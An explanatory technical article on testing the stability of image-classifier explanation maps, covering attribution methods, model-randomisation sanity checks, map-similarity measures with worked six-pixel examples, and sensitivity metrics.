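# Measuring the stability of image explanations under occlusion, noise and distribution shift

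## Explanation maps and the properties that are tested

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "kingfisher" or "pneumonia". An explanation map, also called a saliency map, attribution map or sensitivity map, is an image-sized grid of numbers that records how much each pixel or region contributed to that label. When drawn in colour over the picture, it becomes a heatmap. Engineers and doctors use these maps to check whether a network relied on the bird or the lesion, or on something else in the picture.

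The explanation method, which is the procedure that computes the map, can go wrong even when the label is right, so researchers test these methods. One popular test measures stability. Researchers cover part of the picture, add noise, rotate it or take a picture from another source, then compute the map again and measure how much it changed. Because every map depends on both the method and the network, it can change because the method is erratic or because the network responded differently to the altered picture, and the stability score can look the same in both cases.

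### From class score to map

For a picture $x$ the network first computes one raw number per class, the class score or logit $S_c(x)$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P_c(x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

A class's score (its logit) and its probability can change separately. Suppose a network with only two classes gives a picture a logit of 4 for kingfisher and 2 for jay, so the kingfisher probability is 0.88. If covering something that counted only towards jay lowers the jay logit to 0, the kingfisher probability rises to 0.98, although the kingfisher logit is still 4. When Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated pictures to maximise a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, they used the logit because an optimiser can raise the probability just by lowering the other classes' logits.

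The same authors computed the plain gradient map, $\partial S_c/\partial x$. Each entry is the rate at which the class score $S_c$ changes with the value of that pixel. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map. For colour images, they kept the largest absolute value among the three channels at each pixel.

A gradient is local, which causes trouble where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, even though the move from 0 to 2 is the entire reason the output is 1. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline picture $\bar{x}$, often plain black, fades in the real picture along a straight line, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

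$$E_{\mathrm{IG}}(x) = (x-\bar{x}) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the result is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, which equals the change in output. In general, the entries of the map add up to the score of the picture minus the score of the baseline.

Plain gradient maps also look grainy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) averaged the gradient maps of many noisy copies of a picture. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the picture's value range worked well for them, and they saw little further change beyond 50 copies.

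*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which changes the backward pass at every ReLU, the unit that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. An ordinary gradient passes back through any ReLU whose input was positive. Guided backpropagation also sets the gradient to zero wherever it is negative, and it produces crisp maps.

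Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju and colleagues, uses the output of the last convolutional layer, which is a stack of coarse feature maps. It averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get that map's weight, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative totals to zero. In a standard ResNet-50 with a 224 by 224 pixel input, the resulting map has only 7 by 7 cells, so the software enlarges it until each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The survey *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) describes this low resolution as an inherent limitation.

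Three further methods need no gradients, only the network's output for pictures with parts missing. Occlusion sensitivity, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), slides a plain patch across the picture and records how far the class score drops at each position. LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, cuts the picture into superpixels (patches of similar colour), switches random subsets of them off, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from the superpixels still on. The model's weights form the map. RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, multiplies the picture by each of thousands of random soft-edged masks, then averages the masks, weighting each by the class score of the resulting picture.

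SmoothGrad, LIME and RISE all use random numbers, so two runs on the same image give slightly different maps unless the experimenter fixes the random seed. Without a fixed seed, the agreement between two such runs is the most that a stability test can find for these methods.

### Five properties that come apart

Suppose a network was trained to recognize birds on photographs in which nearly every kingfisher sits above a river. A new photograph shows a kingfisher on a branch, with water behind it. Researchers could measure five things.

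| Property | Measurement on the kingfisher photographs |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of photographs that the network labels correctly |
| Model robustness | Share of photographs that keep their label after a change, such as added noise or a covered tail |
| Stability | Similarity of the explanation maps before and after that change |
| Faithfulness | Agreement between the map and what actually drives the kingfisher score |
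| Localisation | Overlap between the map and the outline that a person drew around the bird |

The literature uses these terms more loosely. Many papers call the stability of explanations "robustness", which is easy to confuse with the robustness of the network's predictions.

Suppose the network has learned to detect the river instead of the kingfisher. It is still very accurate on photographs with rivers. A faithful map highlights the water, so localisation is close to zero even though the explanation method is working correctly. A method that simply outlines the most prominent object in any picture would score very well on localisation but poorly on faithfulness, and its heatmap would wrongly suggest that the network recognises kingfishers. In a milder, real case, Sundararajan and colleagues' map for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly also marked pixels on the leaf, which may well have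 been evidence. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that larger networks don't reliably bring the maps closer to the object.

Stability is the easiest of the five properties to achieve trivially. A method that highlights the same central region in every image is perfectly stable, but its maps are not faithful to the model. It would even score fairly well on localisation in bird photographs, because the bird is usually near the centre.

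The network can also be robust while the map is not. Smilkov and colleagues changed a picture in a random direction by an amount too small for a person to see. The network classified every picture along the way correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel still varied widely. A map can also stay the same when the prediction changes, as when covering a kingfisher's beak changes the label to jay but the map still traces the same outline of the bird.

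If an occlusion covers a kingfisher's beak, the network may keep the label "kingfisher" by relying on the orange breast instead. Accuracy and model robustness are then unaffected, but a faithful map has to change because the network's evidence changed, so a low stability score is the correct result. Faithfulness also doesn't require a correct label. If the network calls the bird a jay because of its blue plumage, a map that highlights the blue plumage is still faithful.

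Sundararajan and colleagues abandoned empirical scoring for axioms because every test they could think of failed to separate three sources of a bad result: artefacts of the altered picture, faults in the network and faults in the explanation method. Most later researchers have kept using empirical tests, but have tried to hold the network's contribution fixed.

### Two roles of occlusion

Occlusion, hiding part of a picture, is used in two different tests. In a stability test, the experimenter covers the kingfisher's tail with a grey rectangle, without consulting any map, then computes the map again and compares it with the original. In a deletion test, the experimenter removes the pixels that a single map ranks highest and records a series of kingfisher scores to see how fast they fall. A fast fall counts as evidence of faithfulness.

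A grey rectangle over the tail can therefore be used in either test, and "robustness to occlusion" in a paper may refer to either one. Occlusion sensitivity, LIME and RISE add to the confusion because they also hide parts of the image to make a map. These methods probably have some advantage in a deletion test, which scores them on roughly the operation they were built from.

### The measurement, step by step

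Stability studies differ in nearly every detail, but most of them fit one sequence.

1. Perturb the picture $x_i$ with a change $T$, such as noise, a covered patch or a rotation.
2. Check the prediction. Many studies keep a pair only if the network gives both pictures the same class, a rule known as a prediction-preserving filter.
3. Recompute the map on the altered picture, for the same class $c$ as before.
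4. Align the maps. After a rotation of 20 degrees, the second map needs turning back by 20 degrees; after an occlusion, the experimenter has to decide whether the covered pixels count.
5. Compare the two maps with a similarity measure $s$, for instance the correlation of their pixel rankings.
6. Average over the pairs.

With $K$ for the set of pairs that survive the second step and $A$ for the alignment, the result is

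$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i \in K} s\big(E_c(x_i),\; A\,E_c(Tx_i)\big)$$

The prediction check can change the stability score even when the explanation method stays the same. Suppose we test five photographs. Four pairs keep their label, with similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and one pair flips from kingfisher to jay, with a similarity of 0.2. Stability is 0.75 with the check, at a retention rate of four in five, and 0.64 without it.

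Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, followed most of this sequence on chest X-rays, but they changed the network instead of the images, comparing maps from an early and a late stage of training. Of 3,354 test images, they kept the 2,430 that all three of their networks classified correctly at both stages, a stricter condition than an unchanged label. They scaled every map to run from 0 to 1, kept the cells above 0.2, and divided the area shared by two maps by the total area covered by either map. They then averaged these scores, giving extra weight to rare diagnoses.

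After training, all three networks scored above 0.99 on AUC, a measure of how reliably a classifier ranks true cases above the others. With LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, map overlap was 0.777 for InceptionV3, 0.699 for DenseNet201 and 0.519 for ResNet50V2. With Grad-CAM++, another relative, it was 0.690 for DenseNet201, 0.643 for InceptionV3 and 0.383 for ResNet50V2. A near-perfect AUC evidently does not guarantee stable maps, and the ranking of the networks by stability depended on the explanation method.

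### The model-randomisation check

Stability tests change the image and keep the network fixed, whereas *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when the image stays the same and the network changes. The researchers replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, a network for recognising everyday photographs, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working down. After each stage, they compared the new map with the original. If a method's map still looks the same once the weights are random, it can't be showing what the network learned, so high similarity is a failure in this test.

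The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as layers were randomized, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed, even with every layer random. Integrated Gradients fell in between. The outline of the bird stayed visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar, but when the signs were kept, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The paper also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no network or training, and guided backpropagation's maps were among the most similar to it.

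Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why. They analyzed a small network with one layer of random filters, each applied to a small patch of the image. A filter takes part in the backward pass only if its response to the patch was positive, so the remaining filters all point somewhat in the direction of that patch. The plain gradient adds these filters with random positive and negative weights, which produces noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the sum averages out to the patch itself, and the patches together form the image. With enough filters, the map is approximately the input image, whichever class is being explained. For filters of size 3 by 3 by 3, they estimated that a close recovery needs about a thousand filters at most.

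That proof covers random networks, but a trained VGG-16, an older photograph classifier, showed the same behaviour. Its guided backpropagation map of a tabby cat was almost identical for the cat class and for classes picked at random. Such a method should also do well on stability, because its map is nearly a copy of the photograph, and slight noise barely changes the photograph.

The check has since become routine, but its results are less clear than they seemed in 2018. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that when a picture has one centred object, a trained and an untrained network may both respond mainly to that object, so similar maps prove little. They pasted pairs of photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object that belonged to one group of classes. Guided backpropagation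 now passed the check, marking only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the untrained one.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients in a faithfulness test that replaced image regions with a blurred copy, although it ranks below them in randomisation checks. They offer two reasons for the reversal. First, a map of pure noise passes the randomisation check because two noisy maps never resemble each other, and gradient maps are noisy. Second, when only the top layers are randomised, the lower layers still work as before. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map has to mark the lake as irrelevant both before and after randomisation.

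Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing maps, but this narrowed the largest gap between methods on VGG-16 only from about 0.38 to 0.34. Another measures how much more disordered a map becomes once the whole network is random, instead of comparing maps. No method consistently scored best. The test still seems worth running as a necessary condition, though *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explicitly calls it insufficient, and it's a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

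The result of a randomisation test also depends on how the maps are compared. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), LIME maps kept a correlation of about 0.86 in their local edge directions after randomisation, but their pixel rankings agreed poorly. LIME takes its superpixels from the image, so randomising the network doesn't change their outlines. The measures disagree more starkly in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests a network that produces its own explanation maps. After full randomisation, the old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a clear failure of the test, but the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

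## Comparing two explanation maps

Similarity measures can disagree as sharply as they did in *qZACH-ViT* because each one uses some features of a map and discards others. The experimenter also discards some features when preparing the maps, before applying any formula.

### Choices before the comparison

Many methods give positive values to pixels that counted towards a class and negative values to pixels that counted against it. Suppose noise changes the value of the water behind a kingfisher from +5 to −5. The absolute values are unchanged, but in a ranking by signed values the water drops from the top to the bottom. If the experimenter keeps only positive values, the water disappears from the second map. In the randomisation test by Adebayo and colleagues, the treatment of signs alone decided whether Integrated Gradients looked stable.

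An explanation of a colour picture gives three values per pixel, one for each colour channel, and the way they are combined can change the map. If the values are 5, −5 and 0, their sum is 0 but their largest absolute value is 5. *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) sums the channels and then keeps only the positive totals. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) keeps the channels separate, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values to compare instead of 50,176.

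The next step is to normalise the maps. Min-max scaling subtracts each map's smallest value and divides by its range, so every map runs from 0 to 1. This hides any change in overall strength and makes the whole map depend on its most extreme pixel. For example, if a map has the values (10, 8, 3, 2, 1, 0), three pixels lie above 0.2 after scaling. If the first value were 100 instead of 10, only that pixel would.

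Some measures also need a mask that marks each pixel as important or not. If the mask is made with a fixed threshold, such as 0.2, its size can vary from map to map. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) compares networks before and after their weights are stored at lower precision. It instead keeps the top K per cent of pixels in each map, so all masks have the same size.

Maps with different resolutions must be resized to the same grid before they can be compared. Enlarging a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map to match a 224 by 224 image turns 49 values into 50,176 without adding information.

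### The measures on a six-pixel example

Write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the values of two prepared maps at pixel $i$, and $n$ for the number of pixels. As an example, take three maps of a picture that is a single row of six pixels:

- A = (10, 8, 3, 2, 1, 0)
- B = (8, 10, 3, 2, 1, 0)
- C = (10, 8, 0, 1, 2, 3)

B swaps the two strongest pixels of A. C leaves those alone and reverses the four weak ones.

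Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

The distance between A and B is 2.83, and the distance between A and C is 4.47. Distance depends on scale, so a copy of A with every value halved is 6.67 from A, further than C, even though its pixels rank in the same order.

Pearson correlation removes differences in overall level and strength:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

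A few very strong pixels can dominate it. Spearman correlation avoids that by applying the same formula to the ranks of the pixels. If no two pixels tie, it simplifies to

$$\rho_s = 1-\frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pixel $i$. For A and B the squared rank differences add up to 2, which gives 0.943. For A and C they add up to 20, which gives 0.429. The cost of using ranks is that a swap between two irrelevant background pixels counts as much as a swap between the two strongest ones. In a photograph where the bird fills a twentieth of the frame, Spearman correlation is mostly about the background.

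Top-k Jaccard overlap looks only at the strongest pixels. With $S_k$ and $T_k$ for the sets of the $k$ highest-ranked pixels in each map, it is

$$J_k = \frac{|S_k \cap T_k|}{|S_k \cup T_k|}$$

Some studies divide the number of shared pixels by $k$ instead. Neither version accounts for the order of pixels within the top $k$ or for any pixels outside it. Intersection over union (IoU) at a threshold divides the number of pixels above a value such as 0.2 in both maps by the number above it in at least one map. With that threshold, a pixel at 0.21 counts the same as one at 1.

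The structural similarity index, SSIM, came from research on image quality. It compares small windows of the two maps and averages the results. For one window, with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$,

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar used windows of 11 by 11 pixels, with $c_1=0.01^2$ and $c_2=0.03^2$. SSIM can range from −1 to 1 (*Enhancing Vision Transformer Explainability Using Artificial Astrocytes*, 2025). It gives very high scores to empty regions because both windows are blank and therefore match.

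Centre-of-mass displacement reduces each map to its balance point. If $p_i$ is the position of pixel $i$ in a picture of height $h$ and width $w$, then

$$m(a)=\frac{\sum_i a_i p_i}{\sum_i a_i}, \qquad \Delta=\frac{\lVert m(a)-m(b)\rVert}{\sqrt{h^2+w^2}}$$

A map with one bright spot on the left and another on the right can have the same balance point as a map with a single spot in the middle, so $\Delta$ can be zero for maps that have no bright regions in common.

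| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 2.83 | 4.47 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.951 | 0.878 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.943 | 0.429 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Top-3 Jaccard overlap | 1 | 0.5 |
| IoU above 0.2, after min-max scaling | 1 | 0.5 |
| SSIM, one window, after min-max scaling | 0.951 | 0.878 |
| Movement of the centre of mass, in pixels | 0.08 | 0.42 |

By top-1 overlap, B has changed completely and C not at all. In every other row, C is further from A than B is, even for top-3 overlap, which differs from top-1 only in the choice of $k$. I don't think either result is wrong. If a doctor takes a biopsy at the brightest spot, using B instead of A would change the biopsy site, while using C would not.

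### The scores of unrelated maps

A similarity of 0.6 means little unless we know what two unrelated maps would score. That score depends on the measure and on what the maps look like. The next table gives approximate values, calculated from the formulas, for two kinds of unrelated maps of 224 by 224 pixels. The noise maps have an independent random value between 0 and 1 at every pixel. The square maps are 0 everywhere except in one 32 by 32 pixel square, where they are 1. The square is placed at random but never overlaps the square in the other map.

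| Measure | Two noise maps | Two square maps |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 91 | 45 |
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | 0 | −0.02 |
| Spearman rescaled to (ρ + 1)/2 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Top-100 Jaccard overlap | 0.001 | 0 |
| IoU above 0.2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| SSIM, 11 by 11 windows | near 0 | 0.93 |
| Centre-of-mass displacement | 0.001 | 0.34 on average |

Adebayo and colleagues compared random noise with gradient maps of 50 photographs, and the average Spearman correlation and SSIM were both within 0.001 of zero. This result applies to grainy maps that fill the picture, but it doesn't carry over to sparse ones. Two square maps whose squares never touch still get an SSIM of about 0.93, because most windows are blank in both maps.

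Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescaled the Spearman correlation so that all their measures run from 0 to 1, which makes the score easy to misread. A rescaled score of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.2, while a top-100 overlap of 0.1 is far above chance, even though it looks much lower. Averaging the two therefore mixes scales on which chance agreement has different values.

Two unrelated maps of $n$ pixels share, on average, $k/n$ of their top $k$ pixels. In *The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023), $k$ was a quarter of all pixels, so unrelated maps would share 25 per cent of their top pixels. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) gives results for the top 5, 10, 20 and 25 per cent, so a reader can see whether a finding depends on $k$.

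At a fixed threshold, the IoU expected by chance rises with the area of the masks. This may explain an odd result in the chest X-ray study by Elangovan and Ting. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the highest IoU of the three networks but the lowest Pearson correlation, at 0.220. With Grad-CAM++, ResNet50V2 had the lowest IoU but the highest correlation, at 0.506. Elangovan and Ting interpret such gaps as a sign that a network keeps the location of its evidence but reorganises the pattern. That could be right, but if InceptionV3's masks cover most of each X-ray, which their areas would show, IoU would be high even for poorly related maps.

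Cosine similarity, which is Pearson correlation without subtracting the means, has a similar problem. Two unrelated noise maps with values between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.75, so the 0.963 reported in *qZACH-ViT* is less impressive than it sounds if those maps have only positive values.

Real explanation maps often share a bias towards the centre, where photographers put the object, and this raises the similarity score of unrelated pairs. An easy remedy is to compare each map with the map of a different picture, using the same method and network, and to report that score next to the stability score.

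### Why coarse and smooth maps score higher

Suppose each map is the sum of a signal that stays the same when the picture is changed and noise that is independent between the two maps. If signal and noise have equal variance, the maps have a Pearson correlation of $1/(1+1)=0.5$. Suppose each map is then averaged over cells of 32 by 32 pixels, as coarse as Grad-CAM's. If the signal is roughly constant within a cell and the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, averaging 1,024 pixels divides the variance of the noise by 1,024 and leaves the signal almost unchanged. The correlation rises to about $1/(1+1/1024)$, or 0.999. This increase comes entirely from the lower resolution of the maps, since the network and the change to the picture are the same.

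Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, proved that replacing every pixel with the average of its neighbourhood never increases the Euclidean distance between two maps. In their experiments with Integrated Gradients, averaging over 3 by 3 pixels also raised the Spearman correlation between maps on all four datasets they tried.

The proof applies to maps that are not rescaled afterwards. Min-max scaling stretches a smooth map back to the full range. The map's bright areas are broad, so when one moves, thousands of pixels change by a large amount. A coarse map can therefore look very stable when measured by correlation but very unstable when measured by distance. Histogram intersection favors broad maps. It scales each map to sum to 1 and adds up the smaller of the two values at every pixel, which gives two unrelated noise maps a score of 0.67.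 *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), which compares measures for maps that predict where people look, points out that sparser maps score lower on this measure.

Enlarging a Grad-CAM map causes a different problem for top-k overlap. The 100 highest values all sit around the centre of the map's strongest cell, so the overlap is close to all or nothing, depending mostly on whether the same one of the 49 cells was strongest in both maps.

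A coarse map can be good enough, for example when a doctor only needs to know which part of the lung mattered. But Grad-CAM's map has 49 values and the plain gradient map has 50,176, so comparing them at their native resolutions partly measures the difference in resolution. Averaging the gradient map down to the Grad-CAM grid first would be fairer.

### One-pixel shifts

Top-k overlap penalizes small shifts most for methods that produce fine detail. If the 100 strongest pixels trace the edge of a wing in a line one pixel wide, moving the line sideways by one pixel reduces the top-100 overlap from 1 to 0, though a person sees no difference. If the pixels instead form a solid 10 by 10 block, the same shift leaves 90 of them shared and a Jaccard overlap of 0.82. Correlation and distance have the same problem because they also compare each pixel only with the one at the same position.

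Kamath and colleagues argued that this makes explanations look more fragile than they are. In one photograph of a flower, a deliberately chosen small change to the picture left only 14 per cent of the top 1,000 pixels of an Integrated Gradients map in place. Their alternative counts a pixel as matched if it lies close to a top pixel of the other map. With $N_w(S_k)$ for all pixels within $w$ steps of $S_k$, horizontally, vertically or both, the score is

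$$\frac{|N_w(S_k)\cap T_k|}{k}$$

or the same with the two maps exchanged. For the flower, it was 0.25 or 0.37 with a tolerance of one pixel, depending on the direction, and 0.40 or 0.62 with two. On ImageNet photographs with random noise, a tolerance of three pixels raised the average score of plain gradients on a ResNet-50 from 0.38 to 0.79, and that of Integrated Gradients from 0.26 to 0.71.

The tolerance can also change which network scores better. With Integrated Gradients, a ResNet-50 trained on images altered to fool it (adversarial training) scored worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on plain overlap (0.19 against 0.26), but slightly better with a three-pixel tolerance (0.73 against 0.71).

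I'd be careful with the higher scores, though, because the tolerance also raises the score expected by chance. A tolerance of three pixels puts a 7 by 7 window around each top pixel. If 1,000 top pixels are scattered at random over a 224 by 224 picture, their windows cover about 60 per cent of it, so an unrelated map would score about 0.6, compared with 0.02 for plain overlap. Clustered pixels cover less, but the paper's second proposal, to pick top pixels that are not close neighbours, spreads them out and so increases coverage. With that rule, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network layer by layer, went from 0.25 to 0.75. Some of that gain probably comes from the increased coverage alone.

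Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps, and counted 70 per cent of the answers as agreeing with the tolerant measure and 30 per cent with plain overlap. But the 70 per cent included answers from people who preferred the altered picture's map to the original picture's map, and that preference is weak evidence of whether the two maps looked alike.

A fixed tolerance still counts a shift of four pixels the same as a shift of 100 if both exceed it. Earth Mover's Distance, listed in the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025), avoids this cut-off by measuring how much importance has to move, and how far, to turn one map into the other. It needs far more computation on a full-size map.

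### The Genoa comparison on medical images

Repetto and colleagues compared three measures: Euclidean distance, SSIM and their own Convolution Density Agreement. They tested ten explanation methods and eight networks on skin photographs, chest X-rays and retinal scans.

Their agreement measure first replaces each pixel by the average of the 3 by 3 pixels around it. It then divides the map by its sum, so that the values form a probability distribution. The last step compares the two distributions $D_a$ and $D_b$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each lies from their average $M$:

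$$\text{agreement} = 1-\tfrac12\sum_i D_{a,i}\log_2\frac{D_{a,i}}{M_i}-\tfrac12\sum_i D_{b,i}\log_2\frac{D_{b,i}}{M_i}$$

Smoothing makes the measure tolerant of small shifts. Suppose a map has a single bright pixel that moves one step to the side. Without smoothing, agreement is 0. With smoothing, the pixel becomes a block of nine, six of which overlap with the new block, so agreement is 0.67. Agreement falls to 0.33 after a move of two steps and to 0 after three or more. Smoothing adds only this tolerance of two pixels, on images 224 pixels wide. Nothing in the formula represents lesions or lungs, although the paper presents the measure as capturing high-level semantic differences.

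The researchers applied two sorts of change. In the adversarial test, an algorithm looked for a barely visible alteration that weakened the most important pixels of the map while the network kept its label. They ran this on 100 pictures per method. In the natural test they lowered the contrast, compressed the file as a JPEG or added speckle noise, on all test pictures. These are the results for ResNet50 on the skin photographs:

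| Method and change | Agreement | SSIM | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, adversarial | 0.75 | 0.29 | 17.3 |
| DeepLIFT, adversarial | 0.62 | 0.47 | 11.5 |
| SmoothGrad, adversarial | 0.78 | 0.62 | 9.5 |
| Grad-CAM++, adversarial | 0.62 | 0.53 | 50.1 |
| Plain gradient, JPEG | 0.76 | 0.25 | 18.5 |
| DeepLIFT, JPEG | 0.58 | 0.42 | 12.1 |
| SmoothGrad, JPEG | 0.77 | 0.61 | 9.6 |
| Grad-CAM++, JPEG | 0.83 | 0.78 | 25.9 |

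Under JPEG compression, Grad-CAM++ is the most stable method by agreement and SSIM but the least stable by distance, as you would expect from a coarse map with broad bright areas. Accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.77 under compression, so some maps may have changed because the network's prediction did.

In the adversarial test, the plain gradient ranks second by agreement and last by SSIM. Repetto and colleagues conclude that the overall structure of its maps survives even though individual pixels change, and they recommend agreement for images. I'm not convinced that the results support this conclusion, because the study gives no chance level for agreement. By the formula, two unrelated noise maps with values between 0 and 1 would score about 0.99, because both are nearly flat after smoothing. Real gradient maps are much more uneven, so their chance level must be lower, but unless we know it,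 we can't tell whether a score of 0.75 reflects preserved structure.

The study names SmoothGrad as the most robust method for convolutional networks, but with ResNet50 its SSIM barely depended on the kind of damage. On the skin photographs, the SSIM was 0.62 after the attack, 0.62 after the loss of contrast, 0.61 after JPEG compression and 0.61 after speckle noise. On chest X-rays, the network's accuracy was 0.94 with lowered contrast and 0.64 with speckle noise, while SmoothGrad's SSIM was 0.61 and 0.62. The score may mostly reflect the random noise that SmoothGrad itself adds. Comparing two SmoothGrad runs on the same untouched picture would test this.

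The measures also ranked explanation methods differently on vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a set of patches. The study compared AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, with LibraGrad, which changes the backward pass and which the researchers combined with Grad-CAM++. For the standard transformer, ViT, on JPEG-compressed skin photographs, LibraGrad had higher agreement (0.79 against 0.59), but AttnLRP had higher SSIM (0.76 against 0.42) and a smaller distance (11.7 against 71.2). Under attack, AttnLRP did better on all three measures, though its agreement was only slightly higher (0.87 against 0.84).

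## Stability under small changes and noise

A similarity measure compares one pair of maps. To score an explanation method's stability under small image changes, researchers also need to choose which altered images to test and whether to report the average or the largest change in the map. The usual metrics measure instability, so lower values are better.

### Lipschitz estimates and sensitivity

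Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divided the change in the map by the change in the picture and took the largest ratio within a small radius $r$:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\frac{\|E(x)-E(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

The result is a local Lipschitz estimate. A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The estimate was used only to compare methods, and no target value was set.

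Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, dropped the division and called the result max-sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|E(x')-E(x)\|$$

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) defines average sensitivity, which instead averages the distance over the neighbours. It takes the neighbours from the dataset and counts only those that the network puts in the same class as the input. Datasets rarely contain two photographs that close to each other, so image studies usually make neighbours by adding noise. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports the maximum as well as the average, because an acceptable average can hide one very large change.

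A two-pixel image shows how the metrics differ. Let the class score be the larger of the two pixel values, $S(x)=\max(x_1,x_2)$. A network can compute this score with one ReLU unit, because $\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. The gradient map is (1, 0) if the first pixel is brighter and (0, 1) if the second is. In the table, the first pixel is brighter by a small gap, and each pixel may change by up to 0.1.

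| Gap between the pixels | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 13 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Max-sensitivity | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

If an explanation jumps between two inputs, the Lipschitz estimate grows without limit as the distance between them shrinks. Yeh and colleagues point out that this can happen with the gradient of any ReLU network, whereas max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the explanation's values are bounded. A very large Lipschitz estimate may therefore mean only that the image is close to a point where the gradient jumps.

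Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched handwritten digits from MNIST for the small change to an image that most altered its explanation. They used 200 evaluations per method, but only 40 for the slower methods, LIME and SHAP (which divides the score among the pixels by a rule from game theory). Small changes affected every method considerably, and LIME the most. The researchers also made an almost invisible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff. The network's probability for the breed was 0.7308 for one version and 0.7307 for the other, but the gradient maps looked very different.

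LIME's result needs careful interpretation because the method gives different maps for the same picture unless the random seed is fixed. The numerator of the ratio therefore doesn't shrink as the altered picture approaches the original, and a search can make the ratio arbitrarily large by trying smaller changes.

### Sampling the neighbourhood

Nobody can compute a map for every picture within the radius, so Yeh and colleagues sampled:

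1. Compute the map of the original picture and scale it to unit length.
2. Draw a random picture in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than $r=0.1$.
3. Compute and scale its map, and measure the distance between the two maps.
4. Repeat this for 50 random pictures and keep the largest distance.
5. Average the result over 50 original pictures.

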